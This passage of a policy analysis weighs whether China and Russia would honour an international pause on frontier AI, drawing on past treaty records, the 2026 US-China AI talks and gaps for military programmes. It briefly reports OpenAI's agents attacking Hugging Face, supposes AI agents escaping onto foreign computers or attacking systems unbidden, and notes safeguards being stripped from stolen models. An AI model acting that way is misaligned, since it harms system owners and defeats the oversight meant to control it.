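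Beijing would therefore probably want looser controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi Jinping's main requests in September, or a cap on American data centres. Looser controls would make a pause more attractive to China but more dangerous for the United States, because with more chips, China could catch up faster if it cheated, as in Gan's example of near equals. A cap on both countries' chips would avoid that danger, but it would make China's disadvantage permanent unless it let China build up to the American level. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in ABC News what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington kept restricting China's access to frontier compute, and nobody has given her a good answer.

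China has also built much of its influence in AI on open-weight models, which other countries can use without depending on an American company. Models already published would remain available during a pause, but no better ones would follow. Rules against publishing the weights of powerful models would hurt Chinese developers far more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to closed models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council a practical argument for openness. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in the summer, the safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using them to defend it, so the team used an open Chinese model.

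China could, however, have reason to want a pause. If Chinese leaders expect AI to take over most AI research, the country with more chips may pull away quickly, and a pause would at least prevent that. Their interest in a pause depends largely on whether they focus on the seemingly small gap in models or the larger gap in chips. Recent benchmark scores would encourage Beijing to think it is about to catch up, which would give it little reason to freeze its position.

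### What the Chinese state can impose at home

If Xi decided to pause frontier AI, the central government could impose the decision on large companies more quickly than Washington could. Since 2023 China has required developers to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was to begin. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Communist Party committees inside many technology companies and research institutes could also help enforce a limit.

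The central government's control is weaker further from Beijing. Local officials advance their careers partly through growth and investment, and a successful laboratory or data centre brings both. Anhui province has long supported the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built much of its development plan around cloud computing centres. During the clean-air campaign of 2013–17, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent inspectors who bypassed local officials. An AI treaty that relied on provincial reports could fail in the same way even if Xi wanted it to work.

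A laboratory could also evade a limit on its own. It might train several models that each stayed below the compute threshold and then merge them, or use smuggled chips that no official register listed. Its compliance department might not stop it. The Chinese retailer Pinduoduo distributed an app that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors' apps. American companies have exploited loopholes too, but Chinese journalists and courts have less freedom than American ones to expose a company that powerful officials want to protect.

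The security services and armed forces are even harder to cover, because civilian regulators have no authority over them. If the Party leadership chose to cheat, no domestic regulator could overrule it. Strong central control makes accidental violations by companies less likely, but it also helps the state hide deliberate ones, so outside inspectors would matter more in China.

The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks material at some of China's civil nuclear facilities alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the national nuclear safety regulator, both of which answer to the Party-led government. This shows that inspection does not require Western-style independent regulators. Competent technical staff, standard records and an outside body that can compare the records with what it finds may be enough. An AI agreement could adopt the same arrangement and present training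 and equipment for local officials as technical assistance, which would be more tactful than presenting them as a response to distrust.

As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civil nuclear facilities to offer for inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency chooses which of those to inspect. The agency has no right to search China for undeclared military work. Copying this arrangement exactly for AI would do little to reassure Washington, because the dangerous data centre would be one that China had left off its list.

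### Three earlier promises

China's record on other agreements gives some indication of when it complies. The three cases below differ in how easily outsiders could detect a violation and in how much China could gain from one.

The first concerns CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010, apart from small exemptions. In 2018 American scientists reported that global emissions had been rising since about 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12.

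Chinese officials inspected foam factories and prosecuted offenders. A 2021 study of the same stations' measurements by Park and colleagues found that by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen below their 2008–12 average. Nobody has shown that Beijing ordered the production, and it seems more likely that the government failed to police small factories. It acted once foreign scientists had evidence it could not easily dismiss, and it had little reason to protect a cheap, banned chemical. But about six years passed between the rise in emissions and the study that located it, and a violator of an AI pause would need only a fraction of that time.

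Stopping cyber-espionage would have required China to give up more. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would steal companies' secrets online to benefit its own businesses. The promise was political and had no inspection procedure. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. The fall began about a year before the pledge, so military reorganisation and American indictments of Chinese officers probably contributed. The threat of sanctions in the summer of 2015 may also have helped.

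The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The American and British governments accused China of breaking the 2015 promise, which China denied. Some analysts think espionage had moved from the armed forces to the ministry's more careful hackers. If so, Washington could have mistaken a change of methods for compliance. A government could similarly hide a breach of an AI pause by moving a secret project from a well-known company to a security agency.

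China's nuclear-testing record is longer, and part of it is in dispute. China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996, declared a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. It has not ratified the treaty, which has never entered into force. Still, for thirty years China has refrained from any explosion large enough for the international monitoring network to identify as a nuclear test. It gave up a lot by stopping, because it had carried out only 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, which left the United States with far more data for maintaining and improving its weapons.

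In February 2026, however, the US State Department accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and trying to muffle the shock. China denied it. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to determine their cause. Its network can reliably detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far smaller. The allegation remains unproven. A compute threshold would create similar uncertainty about training runs near or below it.

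Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but China seems to have kept its promises best when outsiders could measure its conduct and it had little to gain from a violation. The 2015 espionage pledge met neither condition. A state that cheated on a frontier AI agreement without being caught would gain an extremely valuable technology, so the agreement would need much better monitoring than that pledge had.

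### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. Before their September summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI. Meanwhile, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

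The summit ended with two agreements on AI, and each government published its own version. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The agreements set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Beijing said the next exchange would be in November, while Washington said "by November". The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

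The disagreement over the name is harmless, but the texts omit most of what a working channel would need. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's agents escaped onto Chinese computers, the texts would not clearly oblige Washington to report it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit but cited analysts who thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

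The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, their third meeting that year. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some guardrails but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called these "minimum guardrails" and reported that the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal with Beijing but no wider treaty, though he has not explained what such a deal would contain.

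Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but presents the remarks on AI as a request by Xi that the countries coordinate against safety risks. It does not mention guardrails or an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described that understanding the next day in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

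| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | Published: "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Published: "AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel (September) | Published | Published |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump said the leaders agreed that some were needed | Xinhua reported only Xi's call for coordination |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent said the leaders agreed | Absent from Xinhua's account of the meeting |

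The September texts are political promises to talk, and neither country would have to change any training run to keep them. The November guardrails are weaker still, because the two governments have published no common description of them. If either country trained a much stronger model, the other could not point to a written commitment that this broke.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the talks may continue at the G20 summit in Miami in December. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was a much easier subject than AI or chip controls and that early results on it could build trust. So far the two presidents have treated AI as one item in a much larger bargain over tariffs, Taiwan and soybeans. That gives each side something to offer the other, but a quarrel over trade could also end the AI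 talks.

### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control because it would gain an advantage by breaking the rules. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not obey it. China is behind in AI models and hardware, so slowing everyone else while it sped up would help it catch up. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about but did nothing effective to stop.

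They add that inspectors would not know what to look for, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, without any visible change in a country's equipment. They conclude that meaningful verification against an adversary is almost impossible. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and cloud access.

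The strongest argument for doubting that a treaty would bind China is that enforcement would be unequal. An American laboratory that secretly broke a treaty would have much more to fear from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits than a Chinese military laboratory would. The 2015 espionage pledge shows that Beijing can benefit from a promise while its security services work around it. Even so, American law would not keep the United States in a treaty that a president wanted to leave, as the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty showed.

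The case against verification is weaker. A limit on training would cover the chips and electricity that go into a large training run, so inspectors would not have to distinguish a legal brief from a phishing email. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on finding and controlling those chips, including ones already sold. If American officials can do that from outside a hostile country, inspectors inside it should be able to do at least as well. However, Dodge and Hochberg show that present export controls leak, so inspectors could not rely on sales records alone.

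Their account of China's motives also fits poorly with Beijing's answer on 8 December. If Chinese leaders thought they could sign a pause, break it safely and overtake the United States, they had a good opportunity to welcome one, but Mao offered only discussions at the United Nations. Beijing does not seem eager to sign, though perhaps it doubted that Washington would ever agree, or wanted to write the rules itself.

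### When keeping an agreement could serve Beijing

The more hopeful reading rests on the Communist Party's interest in its own survival, and does not assume that Chinese leaders value treaties for their own sake. The Party has spent decades making sure that no company, army or movement in China can challenge it. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten the Party whichever country had built it. Xi has said repeatedly that humans must stay in control of AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to speed up its work on managing AI risks. These statements are easy to make, but they are consistent with the Party's interest in survival, which is a better reason to believe them than diplomatic goodwill.

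On this view, China would keep a pause if a race looked dangerous, if it expected inspectors to catch a secret project in time, and if Washington accepted the same limits. The prospect of being caught would deter Beijing only if it also believed that the United States would then resume development. Limits on chips and large data centres would be easier to check than promises to develop AI responsibly, and American and Chinese researchers have already written a joint paper on verification. The CFC-11 case offers some support, since China corrected a violation that foreigners could measure, but that violation involved foam production, which had no bearing on the balance of power.

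This argument depends heavily on how Chinese leaders weigh the danger of AI against the danger of American dominance, and outsiders know little about that. The leaders may worry about losing control of AI and still think falling behind is worse. If so, they would comply while a pause protected them and prepare to leave once it no longer did. Growing self-sufficiency in chips would make leaving easier, because foreign suppliers would have less to withhold.

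The incident channel could provide some early evidence with much less at stake than in a treaty. The two governments could define a reportable incident, such as an AI agent attacking computers in the other country without instructions, and set a deadline for reporting it. Each would learn of some incidents through its own intelligence and could see whether the other reported them. Honest reports would not prove that Beijing would disclose a secret training run. But if it hid even these incidents, Washington would have good reason to demand far more intrusive inspections before agreeing to pause.

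## Russia's position, capacity and treaty record

Russia would give up much less than China or the United States by agreeing to a pause, because no Russian developer is close to the frontier. But Russia could weaken an agreement between the other two. Russians can download Chinese models that are a few months behind the best American ones, Russia's armed forces are using AI in a war, and its government can veto any Security Council measure against it. Moscow's long arms control record includes the supervised destruction of nearly two thousand missiles and one of the largest known violations of a disarmament treaty.

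### What Moscow has said

Kirill Dmitriev, who runs Russia's sovereign wealth fund and is President Vladimir Putin's envoy for foreign investment, dismissed a slowdown within a day of Amodei's first essay. "You can't put the genie back in the bottle," he wrote on X. He was responding to a Financial Times report that Altman, Amodei and Musk wanted to slow AI development, according to Карымова (2026), *Глава РФПИ высказался о возможности замедлить развитие ИИ*. Dmitriev's job is investment, not arms control, so one sentence from him is weak evidence of how Russia would negotiate.

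Putin spoke at more length on 26 November at AI Journey, an annual conference held by the state-controlled Sber, Russia's largest bank. He wanted to protect the state, infrastructure, citizens and businesses without "excessive prohibitions", in Sputnik's translation (*Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread*, 2026). ПРАЙМ's *Путин на AI Journey* (2026) quotes him in Russian as adding that blocking the technology was "simply impossible". This sounds like Dmitriev's view, but Putin was discussing rules inside Russia, not answering a proposal for an international pause.

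In the same speech, Putin said that Russia must decide for itself what safety and behaviour to require of its models, so he would probably resist foreign evaluators. Sputnik reported that he also said Russia must not be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. Finke hopes for an agreement in which each party holds a digital key to the others' chips, but this would give foreign governments the kind of control Putin warned against.

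Putin has repeatedly called for Russia to develop its own AI models. In November 2025 he called for a national task force on Russian generative models, Reuters reported (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025). "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems," he said (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026 he linked AI to national defence and asked for models that Russians could develop and train without foreign software libraries, according to www1.ru (*The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI*, 2026). Russia has since passed a law that puts domestic models under state control, and it hopes to sell the same approach abroad, according to the Atlantic Council (*Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, 2026).

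Putin was less enthusiastic about frontier models. He told the November conference that having the latest AI does not guarantee technological superiority, that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, and that banks lending to such projects are taking a risk. A leader whose country cannot afford to compete has an obvious reason to say this. But it also suggests a possible deal, in which Russia accepts a ceiling well above anything it can train and benefits when the United States stops pulling further ahead. Putin wants Russian industry to use generative AI in all key sectors by 2030, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia’s AI ambitions*, and most of that work doesn't need a frontier model. He would probably ask for something in return, such as looser sanctions on chips, which would make it easier for Russia to cheat later.

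### What Russia can build

Russian factories make chips by methods roughly twenty years behind TSMC's. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted chip exports to Russia, and TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors. Smugglers have replaced part of the lost supply. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than 1,100 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. If each server held eight Nvidia H100s or similar chips, Russia obtained nearly 9,000 chips. For comparison, xAI's data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

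Russia has also lost many of the people it would need to develop AI. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* (Bendett, 2022), written by an analyst of the Russian military two months into the war, described a "massive impact" from sanctions and emigration. In December 2022, Russia's digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left. The armed forces compete with AI companies for money and staff, and military spending was about 7% of GDP in 2024. The state still funds the AI industry, and Gateway House's *The Kremlin* (2026) counted 38 companies in it.

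In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Sber and to Yandex, Russia's largest search company. The sites held about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity, according to *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026), which cited an estimate that full repairs could take six months. Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data. The industry was already short of chips and electricity, and Putin has ordered new nuclear power plants to supply it.

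The strikes would make an AI agreement harder to verify. Under a law that took effect in March 2026, the digital ministry keeps a register of Russian data centres, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*. Inspectors would want to start from that register, but in wartime an enemy could also use it to choose targets. Russia therefore has good reason to conceal its next data centres or build them underground, even if it never intends to train a forbidden model. Foreign governments would struggle to tell this secrecy from cheating, as the United States did when Saddam Hussein kept inspectors away from his bodyguards.

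Sber and Yandex nevertheless produce large models. In November 2025 Sber published a version of GigaChat with 702 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Sber said it had trained the model from scratch, though the design closely resembles one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro on weights published by another Chinese company, Alibaba. Much of Russia's "sovereign" AI therefore depends on Chinese research.

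Russia has too little computing power to compete at the frontier but may already have enough to break a strict cap on training. DeepSeek-R1, which is about the same size as that GigaChat model, exceeded the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. If Russia put 9,000 H100s in one place and ran them at 40% of their rated speed, they would reach that limit in a little over three days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eleven months, so Russia would be a much smaller concern under a higher cap.

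Using AI takes far less hardware than training it. Anyone in Russia can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Russia's chip shortage limits how many copies it can run at once, but each copy is as capable as one running in Beijing. Russian drones that recognise targets can use small onboard processors, and a cap on frontier training would not affect them. Russia could therefore sign such a cap without giving up its present battlefield uses of AI. Separately, it has resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons at the UN.

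### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspection, and Western governments accepted a treaty without it partly because they thought biological weapons were of little military use. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969.

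The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did ordinary pharmaceutical work alongside research on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and there were no inspectors in either country to show them otherwise.

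In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons facility and asked for an explanation in 1980. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

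By then Western governments had much better evidence from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States complained privately to avoid weakening Gorbachev, and obtained visits to a few sites in 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit more sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and the experts never gained access to the main military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

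Other states could do little about this. The convention lets a party complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto that Russia inherited. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. The United States would face the same choice over whether to accept inspections of its AI companies.

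Yeltsin's admission came thirteen years after the Sverdlovsk leak, but a leader in Gan's example has at most twelve months to respond to a secret advance. Such a delay would be most serious for limits on AI research, because research leaves little for outsiders to see. Russia's missile treaty violation is a closer comparison for large training runs.

### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched much of this work and could return for further checks until the inspection period ended in 2001. After that, each government had to rely on its own intelligence.

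Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, late in that decade. According to the American account, Russia exploited a treaty exception that let countries test sea- or air-launched missiles at any range from a fixed launcher on land. It flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither kind of test was obviously illegal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range. An AI developer could similarly split a forbidden training run into stages that each look permissible.

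American officials raised the missile with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia first said it did not know which missile they meant. After Washington published the missile's designation in 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but insisted it could not fly more than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers a launcher and the missile's container. The United States stayed away because nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at a container. It also kept much of its evidence secret to protect its intelligence sources, so other governments had to accept part of its case on trust. NATO endorsed the accusation in December 2018.

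Moscow in turn said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which Washington denied. The dispute was not symmetrical, but inspectors could have examined Russia's complaint if the treaty had still provided for inspections.

The treaty's commission met without resolving the dispute. The United States imposed restrictions on two Russian companies that had worked on the missile and began research on one of its own, but Russia kept and deployed the 9M729. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at his country, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more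 than 1,200 kilometres.

The United States found the missile years before it left the treaty, but it had no response that would hurt Russia more than losing the missile would. If a party to an AI agreement waited five years between a public accusation and its own withdrawal, it would very likely be too late. It would need to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to restart training and how much of that evidence to show its allies.

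### How New START ended

New START, in force from 2011, had the inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. It limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, and the two sides carried out 328 inspections under the treaty. Both met the limits by the 2018 deadline. They stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

When the United States tried to resume New START inspections in August 2022, Russia refused. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American bases, while the United States said they could still travel. Russia then postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission, and in January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in breach. Because Russia had refused inspections openly, the United States did not need intelligence work to detect the violation.

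Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. He said the West wanted to defeat Russia and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and he objected to American inspections of those bases under such conditions. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. It responded by withholding its own data and refusing visas to Russian inspectors, but it could not make Russia reopen the bases to inspection.

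Russia said it would keep to the warhead limit anyway. Without inspections, the United States gradually became less confident that it was doing so. The State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed within the limit in 2023 but might have exceeded it by a small number for parts of 2024. This uncertainty was tolerable because a few warheads above the limit of 1,550 would not change the military balance, but one undeclared frontier training run might.

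In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally accepted. When the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, Trump said he wanted a new and better one instead of an extension. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, which left them as a voluntary commitment.

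Inspections worked for nine years because both governments wanted them. An AI agreement would be at risk much sooner if a quarrel over Ukraine or Taiwan could shut inspectors out for three years. Negotiators could reduce this danger by letting governments restart training within weeks of any refusal of access, though a government might then restart over an ordinary visa dispute. Remote monitoring would also help, since it doesn't stop when inspectors lose their visas, but a government can disconnect it.

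### Whether a first agreement needs Russia

The United States and China could begin without Russia. A pause by those two would stop nearly all the work it is meant to stop. Bringing in Russia would add demands about Ukraine and sanctions to talks already complicated by tariffs and Taiwan. If lowering the agreement's compute threshold required unanimity, Russia could also block the change for reasons unrelated to AI. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their own nuclear weapons for decades while China, France and Britain stayed outside.

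The INF Treaty shows the risk of leaving a third country out for too long. China never joined and built a large force of missiles in the banned range. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. American officials cited these missiles, along with Russia's 9M729 missile, when the United States withdrew. If Russia stayed outside an AI agreement, it could likewise gradually give one of the parties a reason to leave.

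How soon that happens depends on the cap and on how long the pause lasts. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Russia would probably need years and many more smuggled chips to matter. Under the stricter limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, Russia could legally train a larger model than any new one in the United States or China from the first day. Older, stronger models would still exist, so Russia would not lead immediately. But as algorithms improved, runs of that size would produce more capable models, so a pause lasting decades would have to prevent Russia from carrying them out. A strict cap also fits poorly with Finke's proposed exit clause, because Russia may already have enough chips for a run at the limit.

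Russia could also host AI projects for foreign developers. A Chinese laboratory might send engineers and code to a Russian data centre whose chips did not appear in China's declarations. Beijing might have arranged this or might know nothing about it. An American company could try the same thing. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to outlaw banned work by their own citizens abroad, and an AI agreement should copy that rule, although someone would still have to discover the project before the rule could be enforced.

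Controlling the supply of chips is the best way to prevent this. American officials said in 2024 that about 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China. If Beijing joined a pause but kept selling AI chips to Russia, it would be building up a competitor outside the agreement or creating a place to hide its own AI development. A first agreement therefore needs to limit AI chip exports to non-parties, even though Beijing would dislike applying that limit to Russia.

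Export limits would do much less about stolen models. Russian intelligence officers hacked several American government agencies through the software company SolarWinds in 2020, and they would have good reason to try to steal the weights of a frontier model. A pause would make the theft more rewarding, because a stolen model would remain among the best in the world instead of going out of date within months, as it would in a race. Russia could run it on a modest number of chips, remove its safeguards and use it for research on better algorithms. Signing a treaty would not reliably stop Russian spies from stealing models, so the parties would have to secure theirs whether or not Russia joined.

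Russia does not need to be an original party to a pause of a year or two if China and the United States agree not to supply it with chips or send work there. For a much longer pause, they would have to offer Russia a reason to join. The obvious one is access to chips, perhaps in monitored data centres in a country such as Kazakhstan, where Ukrainian drones would not threaten them. But Putin might well refuse to depend on computers in another country, because a foreign government could switch them off.

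## Military and secret government AI programmes

If the United States and China ordered every AI company on their territory to stop training models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the orders did not cover the armed forces and intelligence agencies, those agencies could continue. They could buy the chips that companies no longer needed, hire researchers who had less work, and start from the best models the companies had already trained. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work, so a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse to hand over its weights. An American company could challenge such a demand in court, though some would willingly accept a contract to supply them.

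Government and company work already overlap. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory later moved the machine to a classified network. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. At 40% of their rated speed, they could reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose in under twelve days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about three years, so a secret programme at the frontier would need a much larger machine or a company's data centre.

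### What existing AI laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If a company also sells the same system to civilians, the Act covers the civilian use. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. A European government could probably train a powerful model for its own intelligence service without the Act applying at any stage.

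Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence entirely. Article 3(2) also lets a government exempt activities that protect its national security interests, such as intelligence work, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

These exclusions do limited damage to laws that mainly protect consumers and citizens' rights. In a treaty meant to stop dangerous models from being built, the same wording would defeat the purpose, because a government could move the work into a defence ministry. Governments have accepted limits on their own armed forces in arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand an inspection of a military site in another country if it suspects a violation. The host may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens, but it must then make every reasonable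 effort to show by other means that it is complying.

### Limits on use, capability and development

A military AI rule can limit how soldiers use a weapon, what the weapon can do, or how developers build the model inside it. With an armed drone, for example, an outside observer would have to check each of these limits differently.

A rule on the military use of AI might require a person to approve every drone strike. Foreign governments could look for violations by reading an army's published doctrine, watching its exercises and investigating suspicious attacks, but a destroyed building looks the same whether a person or a program chose it as the target. The best evidence would be the drone's own records, which the army under suspicion would hold and could alter.

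A rule on capability might ban drones that can choose and attack targets without an operator. Engineers could examine a captured drone for a camera and a processor good enough to recognise targets. But permitted drones may have both, since an operator may want the software to suggest targets. A short software update could then let the drone attack those targets without the operator.

A weapon's software is harder to verify than the number of warheads on a missile. Under New START, an inspector could count the objects on a missile, and a crew that wanted to add warheads later had to do heavy physical work that another inspection might reveal. An army could show inspectors a permitted version of its drone software, then install a different one on a thousand drones after they left. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the code with an earlier one, but a match would show only that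 the code had not changed. To learn how the drone behaves, they would need to test it extensively or read the code, and either would help their own country's forces defeat it. This makes the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe especially severe.

A rule on development might cap the compute that anyone, including an army, uses to train a model. Large training runs leave far more physical evidence than a change in a drone's code, although a government would be much more reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to a military data centre than to a commercial one. A cap would also miss many weapons. A model that recognises tanks takes little compute to train and can run on a drone's own small processor. A ban on autonomous drones would not slow frontier training. Nearly all government promises about military AI concern its use, so governments could comply fully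 and still train stronger models.

### What governments have promised

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (The Public's Radio, 2024). The two governments signed no joint document but published separate accounts, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (White House, 2024) and *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (Dawn, 2024) reported that the Chinese summary echoed the American sentence on nuclear weapons.

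The United States and China probably gave up little by agreeing in Lima not to let AI control nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the promise did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The promise is also narrow, since AI could still interpret satellite warnings, recommend targets and advise a president who had minutes to decide. Russia made no such promise in Lima, and neither side's account of the agreement gave the other a way to check compliance.

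Two months earlier, China had not signed a broader version, as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported. That version was a non-binding blueprint, adopted by 60 of the 100 countries attending a summit on military AI in Seoul, which called for human control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, not just the final decision. China had endorsed a vaguer call to action at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

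In 2023 the United States wrote a political declaration on military AI, which more than fifty countries have endorsed, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing countries promise to review weapons for legality, test them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early version included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it before other countries endorsed the text.

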